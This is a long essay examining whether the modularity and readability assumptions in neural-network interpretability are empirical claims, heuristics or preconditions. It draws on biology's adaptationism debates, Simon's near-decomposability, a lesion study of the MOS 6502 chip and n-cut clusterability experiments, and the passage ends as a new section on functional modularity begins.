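# Modularity and readability in interpretability research: working heuristics or testable claims?

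## The assumptions and three ways of holding them

Interpretability researchers try to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs. They examine the numbers that pass through a network, alter some of them, and try to work out what its parts do. Most of this work starts from two assumptions. The *modularity assumption* is that a network divides into parts that do separate jobs, so researchers can study them largely one at a time. The *readability assumption* is that people can describe those parts, and what they compute, in terms they understand, such as a word, a phrase or a short algorithm.

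Neither assumption is obviously true. Engineers design a car with separate, named parts such as the brakes and the radio, but nobody designs the inside of a neural network that way. Training favours correct outputs, however the network produces them. Whether researchers should establish the two assumptions before relying on them depends on what sort of assumptions they are. Researchers can use an assumption to decide where to look first without believing it, just as a detective can question the spouse first without believing that the spouse did it.

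### Networks and how researchers probe them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous one as its input. A layer turns an input *x* into *a* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), where each row of the matrix *W* holds the weights of one neuron and *b* holds the constants.

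The numbers in *a* are the layer's activations. A layer of 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 activations for every input, which we can treat as one vector, a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a combination of neurons with a fixed weight for each. A single neuron is the special case where all the other neurons have a weight of zero.

Training sets a network's weights, which start out random. A program feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough adjustments, the network can label photographs or continue a text. Its developers chose the architecture, the data and the measure of error, but not the algorithm that the weights ended up implementing, and they mostly do not know what that algorithm is.

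The language models behind chatbots use an architecture called the transformer. It has two main kinds of component: attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and blocks of ordinary neurons. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, explain, every component reads from a shared running vector and adds its own output back to it. Leaving aside some rescaling, the vector after layer *L* is

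*h*_L = *h*_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summing over *k* = 1 to *L*,

where *h*_0 encodes the input, and Attn_k and MLP_k are what the attention heads and the neuron block of layer *k* added. This makes it tempting to credit each component with its own contribution and to regard the network as already divided. The temptation is worth resisting. What each component adds depends on everything that earlier components wrote, and a sum of terms that all depend on one another is not yet a set of parts with separate jobs.

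Anyone who has the network can read every weight and activation, but it is hard to know what they do. Researchers mostly use two experiments to find out. In *ablation*, they remove an internal activation, by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, and see how the output changes. In *patching*, they replace it with the activation from another input. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower stands in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum stands in" with "Rome". A researcher copies one component's activation from the first run into the second. If the model now completes the Colosseum sentence with "Paris", the copied activation carried information that changed the answer.

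Neither experiment alone establishes a component's function. An ablation that ruins the output shows that the output depended on the ablated activation under those conditions. To conclude that the component's function is to produce that output, one must also assume that the component has a function of its own and that the rest of the network kept working as before. The second assumption sometimes fails because later components compensate for the missing one. Barez and colleagues list this "hydra effect" among the reasons why locating a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

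### From three claims to an open problem

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, gave the two assumptions their best-known statement. They had spent thousands of hours examining single neurons, chiefly in an image classifier named InceptionV1, and they compared their work to the early use of the microscope. They made three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
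2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

A *feature* here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections that together perform a task. The claims about features and circuits contain both assumptions, that the network has parts and that we can understand them. The claim about universality adds the hope that what we learn from one network will apply to others.

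Olah and colleagues' main example was a family of neurons that detect curves. Images optimised to excite these neurons contained curves, and so did the photographs that excited them most. When the researchers slowly rotated such a photograph, one neuron stopped firing as the neuron for the next orientation started. The weights leading into the neurons had the shape of a curve. The researchers also set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, following their own account of how the original worked, and the replacement behaved much like the original. These results are good evidence about curve detectors but weaker evidence that networks in general are made of such things. For universality, the researchers had only what they called anecdotal support from a few low-level features that appeared in several vision models.

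They also found *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they found no subtle property that the three share. Such neurons make circuits hard to read because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Elsewhere they found a neuron dedicated to cars, which responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car feature was spread over several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs.

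Their explanation was *superposition*, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction, slightly overlapping with others. The overlap causes a little interference, which does little harm if the features seldom occur together, as with cars and dogs. Superposition relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that networks encode features as directions in activation space. On this view, an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum, *h* ≈ Σ α_i φ_i, where φ_i is the direction of feature *i* and α_i is its strength on the present input. The hypothesis has a strong version, which covers all features, and a weak version, which covers some.

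The neuron that responds to both cats and cars refuted the readability assumption in its simplest form, that each neuron represents one concept. But it is not evidence against the version Olah and colleagues stated, in which concepts correspond to directions rather than individual neurons.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by twenty-nine researchers, describes interpretability work as a cycle of three steps: decompose the network, describe what the components do, and test the descriptions. The first step relies on the modularity assumption and the second on the readability assumption. Sharkey and colleagues report that networks do not naturally divide along the lines of their architecture. Neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, layers are too coarse a unit, and some representations seem to span more than one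 layer. The leading alternative is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions. This method assumes that representations are linear, and Sharkey and colleagues judge that it and its relatives lack solid theoretical foundations.

Even the word "feature" has no settled definition. Olah and colleagues define it as a scalar function of the input, and in practice as a direction. Barez and colleagues allow any geometric structure in activation space, including curved surfaces, that predicts a concept and affects how the model expresses it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that the word sometimes means the thing inside the model and sometimes the property that thing represents. The choice of definition matters for testing the claim that networks consist of features. Finding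 a concept that a network lays out along a curve counts against the claim if a feature must be a direction, but supports it if a feature can also be a curve.

Researchers have also changed how they hold these ideas. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the superposition hypothesis is valid or "merely pragmatically useful", and say that a confused concept can still help. Barez and colleagues write that the field's core hypotheses have not yet been rigorously proven, and they treat linear representation as an approximation that works well in some settings. Williams and colleagues call features a "working assumption", which is not quite the same as a claim about what networks are made of.

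### Claim, heuristic, precondition

Olah and colleagues saw that they were offering their statements both as empirical claims about networks and as "normative claims about how it's useful to understand them". A statement can be right as one kind of claim and wrong as the other. There is also a third possible way of holding these statements.

An *empirical claim* is a statement about networks that some possible observation would count against. Olah and colleagues wanted to make such claims, and they proposed that anyone who understands a single circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Their general claims are harder to make precise, but they were willing to be wrong about them. They gave the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. The third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly mistaken, but cell biology did well without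 it. Similarly, they thought circuits research could survive if universality turned out to be false, although researchers might then have to settle for studying a few important models. They implied that it could not survive the loss of the claims about features and circuits.

A *heuristic* is a rule for searching. We judge it by what it helps us find, and it may be useful without being true. A *heuristic fiction* is a heuristic that people use although they know or suspect that it is false. The phrase comes from Kant, who applied it in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) to what he called ideas of reason, such as the soul or the world as a complete whole. We could never encounter these in experience, but he thought that they guide inquiry towards systematic knowledge. He gave another example from the chemistry of his day. Chemists hardly ever find pure earth, pure water or pure air, he noted,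 but they need the concepts to work out what share each has in what they observe. The "pure features" of interpretability, which each respond to only one thing, may prove useful in the same way.

The German philosopher Hans Vaihinger built a system on this thought in *The Philosophy of "As If"* (1911). He distinguished hypotheses, which must be verified, from fictions, which need only be useful and may be dropped once they have served their purpose. Adam Smith, for example, could reason about trade as if self-interest alone moved people, and anyone who objected that people also have other motives would misunderstand what he was doing. This distinction also obliges anyone who uses a fiction to keep track of where it is false and not to report it later as a discovery.

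A *precondition* is an assumption without which a method would fit anything, so its results could never be wrong. For example, suppose a message is enciphered with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message itself. A code-breaker who may choose any key can turn the ciphertext into any message of the same length, so her "decipherment" is worthless. She needs some restriction on the keys that does not come from the message she hopes to read. An interpretability researcher who translates a network's activations into human terms is in a similar position, because with enough freedom in the translation almost any story will fit. The researcher also needs a restriction, but needing it does not show that it is true of the network, which is a separate and often empirical question.

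People can hold the same claim in all of these ways. One example is the claim that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, Queloz recounts that the philosopher Jerry Fodor took this to be an empirical fact about minds, which could conceivably have exceptions, while his opponents took it to be part of what having a thought means. Queloz himself revives an older view that treats systematic thinking as an ideal to strive for. Kant's interpreters divide along similar lines over his ideas of reason. In *Kant's Ideas of Reason*, Kraus (2025) tries to reconcile a realist reading, on which the ideas refer to real things, with a fictionalist one, on which they refer to nothing. Gava (2022) asks whether using such an idea means assuming something known to be false or something at least possibly true. For Chulanon,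 we could not comprehend anything without these ideas, which makes them a very strong sort of precondition.

### A precedent in biology

Biologists have had a similar argument about how far natural selection explains the traits of organisms. In *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, Godfrey-Smith (2001) clarified it by distinguishing three positions. Empirical adaptationism is the claim that selection is the most powerful force in evolution, so biologists can largely predict outcomes from it alone. Methodological adaptationism is the advice to approach organisms by looking for good design. Explanatory adaptationism is the view that apparent design is the central question of biology and that selection is the answer. None of these positions implies another, so evidence against one may not count against the others.

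The first two carry over to interpretability almost word for word, as the claim that networks have readable parts and the advice to look for them. Godfrey-Smith also discusses how one could defend the advice. If selection does shape most traits, as the empirical claim holds, then looking for design is the best bet. One could also point to the method's track record. A subtler defence, which he credits to a referee and to the philosopher Kim Sterelny, is that looking for the optimum may help even where organisms fall short of it, because the way they fall short gives a clue to what else shaped them. Likewise, a researcher who expects clean, separate parts and finds a mess in one place has learned where to look next.

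Still, most heuristics depend on some factual assumptions. The biologist John Maynard Smith denied that his optimality models required nature to optimise, but admitted that they would be useless if organisms were not fairly well adapted. Similarly, it seems that searching for directions in activation space could still be useful if the strong linear representation hypothesis were false, but probably not if the weak one were. Heuristics can also lead to bad habits. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin argued in 1979 that biologists who always look for adaptations tend to make ad hoc changes to each explanation that fails.

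Explanatory adaptationism also has a counterpart in interpretability, though researchers rarely state it. Godfrey-Smith reads Richard Dawkins as untroubled by the discovery that much genetic change is random drift, because even if selection accounted for only one per cent of molecular change, that would be the one per cent that matters. Someone could similarly grant that most of a network's computation is too tangled to read and still hold that the readable part is the part worth explaining. This is a judgement of importance rather than a finding, because no experiment could refute it.

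Novick argues in *One Kind of Adaptationism* that the three positions are not independent in practice. In her view, every argument for the empirical or the methodological position depends on the explanatory one, and without it only modest claims remain, which adaptationism's rivals could also accept. Whether or not she is right about biology, the worry applies to interpretability. Researchers who defend the search for readable parts by the number it has found have already assumed that finding such parts counts as success. A fair defence needs another measure, such as the one Sharkey and colleagues propose when they define understanding a network as knowledge of its mechanisms that lets people predict its behaviour or achieve other practical ends.

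Godfrey-Smith's scheme does not include preconditions. The closest thing in his paper is Daniel Dennett's claim that adaptationist thinking is "not optional", which Godfrey-Smith rejects. He observes that such claims have a dismal record. Kant declared it absurd to hope for a Newton who could explain a blade of grass by natural laws without design, and Darwin provided the explanation less than seventy years later. Preconditions in interpretability should therefore be modest. An assumption can be indispensable to one method but not to the subject, since somebody may invent another method.

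### Why no assumption faces a test alone

Sorting assumptions in this way is difficult because experiments don't test them one at a time. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that they never do. A prediction follows from a group of hypotheses, so when it fails, the experiment shows that at least one of them is wrong but not which. In the 1840s, Uranus was departing from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers kept the laws and suspected an undiscovered planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also departed from its predicted path, they proposed another planet inside its orbit. No such planet exists, and the error was in Newton's theory of gravity.

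Suppose researchers ablate the circuit they think a network uses to recognise cars, and the network still recognises cars. It may have no separate part for cars. But the researchers may also have picked the wrong part or misdescribed its job, or a second part may have taken over. Sharkey and colleagues write that when a test goes against a hypothesis, researchers must improve either the decomposition or the description of what its components do. That is sensible advice after one failure, but it leaves out the possibility that the network has no good decomposition, and a researcher who always followed it would never reach that conclusion. Williams and colleagues raise a more limited doubt, about whether there is one true decomposition, and suggest that different ones may serve different purposes, so on their view, too, a failed decomposition is a reason to try another.

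Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, thought in 1970 that this kind of stubbornness was normal and even healthy. He described a research programme as having a hard core of assumptions, which its members agree not to blame for failures, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which they adjust instead. For the time being, they treat a claim about the world as if it were beyond testing. Lakatos judged programmes by the effect of these adjustments. A programme is progressive if they lead to new predictions, some of which come true, as with Neptune, and degenerating if they only explain away the last failure. The move from neurons to directions adjusted the belt to protect the core idea that networks have readable parts. Whether it was progressive depends on what the search for directions has since predicted and found.

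Researchers do not always say whether they hold an assumption as an empirical claim, a heuristic or a precondition, and some may never have decided. What they did is often a better guide. In any case where they relied on an assumption, it helps to ask what finding would have counted against it and whether anybody said so beforehand, what they found, and what they then gave up and kept. If they dropped the assumption after an adverse result, they were treating it as an empirical claim. If they kept it because it continued to lead them to things they could check by other means, they were using it as a heuristic, whatever they called it. If no result could have counted against it, and the method would have fitted anything at all without it, the assumption was a precondition, and the method's successes are not evidence that it is true.

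## Decomposition and localization in biology, and a test on a microprocessor

Biologists relied on the modularity assumption long before anyone trained a neural network. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon gave a reason to expect it to hold in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He argued that complex systems arising step by step will usually consist of parts within parts, because systems without this structure would take too long to arise.

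### Two watchmakers and a building

Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the telephone rings, Tempus has to put down his unfinished watch and it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so a call costs him only the unit in his hands. Suppose the chance of an interruption is 0.01 for each part added. Tempus then completes a watch in about 44 of every million attempts (0.99^1000), while Hora completes a unit in about nine attempts out of ten (0.99^10). Hora needs 111 units per watch, but an interruption costs him about 5 parts, against 100 for Tempus. Simon concluded that Tempus takes longer by a factor of

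(1/111) × (100/5) × (0.99^10 / 0.99^1000) ≈ 4,000.

This estimate somewhat overstates Hora's advantage. It assumes that each of his attempts uses five parts, although most succeed and use all ten, and a stricter calculation gives about 2,000. Simon did not take the number seriously. His point was that evolution, too, works much faster when there are stable intermediate forms to build on. Among the possible complex forms, he wrote, hierarchies "are the ones that have the time to evolve."

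He also described how such *nearly decomposable* systems behave. The components within each part interact strongly, but the parts interact only weakly with one another. His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Let *r*_ij be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference. If we list the cubicles room by room, the large values in the matrix of these rates form square blocks along the diagonal, and every value outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is equally warm. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run and depends on the others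 only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the slow changes between rooms.

Simon stressed that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, though he thought that many natural ones are. Calling a particular system nearly decomposable is therefore an empirical claim, since someone could measure its interactions and find no blocks.

Simon's argument for expecting modularity does not carry over easily to neural networks. Gradient descent starts with all the weights in place and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error, rather than assembling the network from parts. Interrupting the training does not make the network fall apart, so Hora's method of building from stable subassemblies has no advantage over Tempus's.

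Another of Simon's examples is closer to gradient-based training. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and a burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 will do. Like the clicks, the gradient indicates partial progress, but the gradient for one weight depends on the current values of the others, whereas each click depends on only one dial. The gradient therefore gives training useful guidance even when the weights are thoroughly entangled, and training can reach solutions that no one could have assembled piece by piece.

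Trained networks might still be modular for other reasons, such as having tasks with separable parts. The philosopher William Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, cites a 1991 system that had to report either the identity or the location of a letter. It contained three small networks and a fourth that selected which of them would respond. During training, one network came to handle locations and another identities. The designers had not assigned these tasks, but they had supplied the separate networks. The example therefore shows that gradient descent can use an existing division, not that it can create one.

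### Mistakes that point somewhere

Biologists searched for mechanisms without first proving that organisms are nearly decomposable. In *Discovering Complexity*, first published in 1993, Bechtel and Richardson examined how researchers in cell biology, genetics and neuroscience did this, and identified two heuristics. *Decomposition* means dividing a system into components and its activity into simpler tasks. *Localization* means assigning those tasks to particular components. As Zednik explains in *Heuristics, Descriptions, and the Scope of Mechanistic Explanation*, Bechtel and Richardson followed Simon in treating discovery as a search through possible solutions. The heuristics lead researchers to consider some possible mechanisms and neglect others, and may lead them to the wrong ones.

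The study of language in the brain is an example. In 1861, the French physician Paul Broca described a patient who could say little except "tan" and whose brain turned out to be damaged in the left frontal lobe. Broca attributed articulate speech to that area. Many of his readers thought it was responsible for language in general. In 1874, Carl Wernicke described patients with damage further back who spoke fluently but made little sense and had trouble understanding others. He distinguished several language tasks and assigned them to different areas.

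In Wernicke's model, information flowed in one direction, but later researchers found feedback between the areas. Bechtel reports a proposal by Terrence Deacon based on electrical stimulation experiments. Stimulating areas close to the motor cortex disrupted the movements of speech, while stimulating those further away affected grammar and meaning. Deacon suggested that distant areas with the same effect form loops and settle into a joint state. Bechtel calls such models *integrated systems*. Their components still have different jobs, but each affects how the others do theirs, so the components are independent only as a first approximation.

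Bechtel thinks a major virtue of simple localizations is that new evidence can expose their faults and suggest a repair. Wernicke's patients showed that Broca's readers had the wrong location for language, and also that "language" was the wrong item to locate. But through all these changes, researchers kept assuming that the brain has parts with different jobs, and revised only the parts and the jobs. They were using this assumption as a heuristic, so its survival is weak evidence that it is true.

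The philosopher William Wimsatt gave a more general account of useful errors in *False Models as Means to Truer Theories* (1987). His main case was the mapping of genes. Paired chromosomes exchange segments, and geneticists used the frequency *r* with which an exchange separates two genes as a measure of the distance between them. Suppose gene B lies between A and C. If exchanges on either side of B happened independently, then

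*r*_AC = *r*_AB + *r*_BC − 2 *r*_AB *r*_BC,

because two exchanges, one on each side, leave A and C together. With *r*_AB = *r*_BC = 0.2, this gives 0.32. Observed values were often higher, because one exchange makes another nearby less likely. The assumption of independence was false, but geneticists needed it to notice the discrepancy and to see how large it was.

Wimsatt also warned that a heuristic's errors are systematic. Researchers who look for causes inside a system tend to simplify its surroundings more than the system itself, and they then credit its parts with effects that depend on the surroundings. Repeating the study does not correct these errors, because they will recur in the same direction.

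Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, raise a more basic objection. They argue that some explanations in systems neuroscience, which studies how large groups of neurons work together, violate both heuristics. Such an explanation might appeal to the overall pattern of connections in a brain and give no region a task of its own. In their view, localization and decomposition define mechanistic explanation, so its defenders must either stretch the concept or admit that there are counterexamples. A follow-up chapter, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, attributes the violations to context and to constraints on the system as a whole, rather than to the practice of describing organisms as networks.

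Bechtel had already answered earlier critics who made a similar case. In his view, they considered only the extremes of fully isolated pathways and systems in which every part does everything. The macaque visual system lies in between. It has 32 known regions and roughly 300 connections, about a third of all possible ones, yet different regions process colour, shape and movement.

Zednik instead gives up the definition and replies that researchers can look for mechanisms with any strategy that narrows the search. His example is the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. To find out how it steers towards a chemical, Izquierdo and Lockery put artificial circuits into a simulated worm, let an evolutionary algorithm adjust them, and examined which settings made the worm steer correctly, rather than disabling more neurons one by one.

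Zednik's reply saves mechanistic explanation by broadening the concept, as Silberstein and Chemero said it would have to. It gives less support to the modularity assumption, because a mechanism in his broad sense need not have the kind of parts most interpretability methods need, which researchers can study largely one at a time. Still, a few exceptions do not refute a heuristic, and mechanists never claimed universal success. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, say only that explaining means finding a mechanism "in many cases in the life sciences". Exceptions become a problem when researchers cannot tell whether the system they are studying is one.

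### A search for Donkey Kong in a chip

It is hard to check on a brain whether they could tell, because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, so it was possible to simulate all 3,510 of its switching transistors. Jonas and Kording had the simulated chip start three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated these as its behaviours.

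In the main experiment, they damaged one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still got far enough to draw its first frame. The outcomes were as follows:

- For 1,560 transistors, all three games failed.
- For 200, two games failed.
- For 186, exactly one game failed.
- For 1,565, every game still drew its first frame.

(The published numbers add up to 3,511, one too many.) A neuroscientist who found 186 neurons that were each necessary for only one behaviour might conclude that each was specialised for that behaviour. By the same reasoning, the chip would have Donkey Kong transistors, which it does not. Its transistors form adders and other simple devices, which carry out the instructions of whatever program is running. If only Donkey Kong needs a certain operation before its first frame, the transistors that perform it will look specific to that game. Jonas and Kording expected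 that such results would not generalise to other games.

The type of damage and the measure of harm make the results even harder to interpret. Jonas and Kording forced the transistor's input high, which kept it on permanently, instead of removing it. A transistor that is stuck on can disturb its neighbours, so a game may fail even if it doesn't depend on that transistor. The study also counted a fault as harmless if it would have ruined the game only after the first frame. Interpretability researchers face the same choices when they decide what value to substitute for an ablated activation and which change in the output to measure.

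The other methods also found patterns, many of them much like those found in brains:

| Method | What Jonas and Kording found | What the chip is actually like |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | There is one physical type of transistor |
| Comparing activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with strong preferences for certain brightness levels | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
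| Correlating 64 transistors | Very weak correlations between most pairs, but strong coordination overall | The interactions between transistors are very simple |
| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms that differ between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which asks whether one region's past helps predict another's future | Registers influence the accumulator, but in Pitfall not the reverse; in Donkey Kong, two parts of the decoder communicate | Registers and accumulator influence each other; the decoder parts work independently |
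| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that track the clock and the switch between reading and writing | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

The chip is highly modular. Engineers can name and locate each module, and they know how its outputs depend on its inputs. The modularity assumption was therefore true, but the methods still failed to recover this organisation and suggested specialised parts that did not exist. So neither finding apparently specialised parts nor failing to find modules is good evidence about whether a system is modular.

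The lesion experiment went wrong in how it decomposed the chip's behaviour into tasks. Jonas and Kording divided the behaviour by game, but the chip's parts are organized by operation, and careful localization could not correct this mismatch. They suggest that lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which code was running, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained any. A set of prompts that all require the same skill can mislead an interpretability researcher in the same way, because a component that matters for those prompts may do something much more general.

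The study is a limited test of decomposition and localization. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains, and they call their use of the methods naïve. They mostly applied each method once, to three games that were only starting up, and did not go on to revise their list of tasks the way Wernicke had. Their results are evidence against inferring function directly from a lesion or a correlation, but much weaker evidence against a long search in which researchers correct their mistakes.

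### From organisms to artificial networks

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, recommend such a search for artificial networks. They argue that researchers should study sufficiently complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. Their model case is the work of Olah and colleagues on curve detectors. Olah and colleagues sorted neurons into families by what they respond to and traced curve detection to a circuit that spans five early layers and about 50,000 weights. They also considered the rival hypothesis that the neurons respond to particular curved objects rather than to curves as such. In tests with artificial images, the neurons responded to curves of any fill or colour, which counted against that hypothesis.

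The hand-built copy of the circuit is an example of what Kästner and Crook call *recomposition*. They regard it as a severe test, one that a false account would probably have failed. The chip study included no such test. Trying to build a machine to run Donkey Kong from the transistors that seemed necessary only for Donkey Kong would have exposed the mistake immediately.

Kästner and Crook answer critics who say that networks defy decomposition by arguing that the evidence so far suggests networks "tend to be decomposable enough" for the approach to be valuable. They do not claim that every network is modular. They regard decomposability as a matter of degree and allow the components to be circuits or patterns spread over many neurons. Their reply is both an empirical claim and a defence of a heuristic, but the claim is difficult to test. They say that only a serious attempt can reveal how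 decomposable a given network is, and that better methods keep extending the range of systems researchers can usefully decompose. Researchers whose attempt fails can therefore blame current methods rather than conclude that the network resists decomposition.

Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), claims less. The paper presents decomposition, localization and recomposition as "discovery heuristics" and gives reasons to treat networks "as if they were mechanisms". The "as if" responds to philosophers who require a mechanism to have concrete physical parts, and does not mean that modularity is a heuristic fiction. A neural network is a mathematical object that usually runs as a series of matrix operations, but Rabiza replies that an explanation of what its components do can leave out the hardware.

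Rabiza concedes that complex networks often resemble non-decomposable systems, in which the behaviour of each component depends heavily on many others. The curve-detector study explained a family of ten neurons in the fifth layer of a 22-layer network, and success on that scale does not guarantee success with a whole model. Rabiza writes that small, local mechanisms may be the most researchers can hope to understand. Where decomposition fails, Rabiza recommends considering explanations that draw on the structure of the whole network, and so treats decomposition as a heuristic.

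Kästner and Crook are right that philosophers cannot settle by reasoning alone how decomposable networks are. But the microprocessor had modules even though the attempt to find them failed, so a failed attempt on a network may not settle the question either. It would help to be able to measure how separate a network's parts are without first working out what those parts do.

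## Modules in the wiring of trained networks

If a network is nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, its large weights should mostly connect neurons within the same part. Researchers can check this from the weights alone, without knowing what any neuron responds to. The check tests only a narrow version of the modularity assumption, because parts with separate wiring do not necessarily have separate functions.

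### Cutting a network into clusters

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) introduced the measure, and *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) extended it to larger networks. Both papers treat a network as a graph in which every neuron, including the inputs and outputs, is a node, and a line joins each pair of connected neurons in adjacent layers. The strength of the line is the absolute value of the weight, so the graph doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits.

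A neuron's *degree* is the total strength of its lines, and the *volume* of a set of neurons, vol(*X*), is the sum of their degrees. Let W(*X*, rest) be the total strength of the lines that lead out of the set. For a division into clusters *X*_1 to *X*_k, the *normalised cut*, or n-cut, is

n-cut = Σ W(*X*_i, rest) / vol(*X*_i), summing over *i* = 1 to *k*.

Each term is the share of a cluster's connection strength that leads out of it. The n-cut is 0 if the clusters are disconnected from each other and about *k* − 1 if the wiring is unrelated to the clusters.

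Suppose a network has inputs a and b, hidden neurons c and d, and outputs e and f. The lines a–c, c–e, b–d and d–f have strength 4, and the lines a–d, b–c, c–f and d–e have strength 1. Dividing the network into {a, c, e} and {b, d, f} cuts the four weak lines, with a total strength of 4. The degrees in each cluster are 5, 10 and 5, so each volume is 20, and

n-cut = 4/20 + 4/20 = 0.4.

Dividing it into {a, b, c} and {d, e, f} would cut two strong lines and two weak ones, giving 10/20 + 10/20 = 1. The n-cut of a network is the lowest value that any division gives. Finding that minimum is intractable for large graphs, so in practice the n-cut is the lowest value an algorithm can find.

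A low n-cut alone is not evidence that training produced modules, because any uneven set of weights will form some clusters by chance. The example's weights can be rearranged within their layers in 36 ways. None of these gives an n-cut below the example's 0.4, but six equal it, so a random arrangement has a one in six chance of matching the example.

The 2020 study made this comparison with real networks. The researchers trained small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, then pruned them by removing the smallest 90% of the weights while training continued. They divided each network into four clusters and compared its n-cut with those of 320 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. They trained ten networks on each of three datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10). They then repeated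 the experiment with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training.

| Dataset | Dropout | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles | Mean n-cut, trained | Mean n-cut, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| MNIST | no | 7 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 1 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 10 of 10 | 1.73 | 2.01 |
| MNIST | yes | 10 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
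| CIFAR-10 | yes | 9 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

Without dropout, five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks were less clusterable than every one of their shuffles. They classified only 42% of new photographs correctly, but this low accuracy doesn't seem to explain the result. The CIFAR-10 networks trained with dropout were no more accurate, and nine of those ten were more clusterable than all their shuffles.

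The differences are mostly reliable but small. Dividing an n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of connection strength that leaves a cluster. For Fashion-MNIST without dropout, this share is 47%, compared with 50% after shuffling and about 60% in randomly initialised networks. The lowest share in the table is 43%. The researchers described the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense", and studying one of these clusters on its own would mean ignoring nearly half of its connection strength.

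Another of their experiments makes it doubtful that the clusters correspond to parts of the task. They trained networks on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which have no subtasks that a network could assign to different clusters. All ten networks that memorised the labels still had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles, with a mean of 1.88, the same as for Fashion-MNIST. Networks that failed to learn random labels showed little or no such effect, so clusterability seems to come from learning rather than from the training procedure alone.

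Filan and colleagues tested the link with subtasks more directly. They put two digits side by side and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum, a task that a network can split into two recognition problems. In the control task, both digits were the same and the network only had to name the digit. Networks trained on the sums were more clusterable relative to their shuffles than the control networks were, but their n-cuts were no lower in absolute terms.

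Results for larger networks were mixed. Six well-known classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffles. A mid-sized network trained on CIFAR-10 was usually no more clusterable than its shuffles unless it was trained with both dropout and pruning. Researchers treated the claim as empirical and kept it in a weaker form that fit these results. The 2020 paper had concluded that learning and pruning select for modularity, whereas its successor says that trained networks are "often" more clusterable than their shuffles.

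### Separate wiring and separate jobs

The n-cut measures *structural* modularity, the extent to which the connections fall into groups. Interpretability researchers mostly want *functional* modularity, in which different parts do different jobs. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built networks whose structural modularity they could set and whose functional modularity they could measure.

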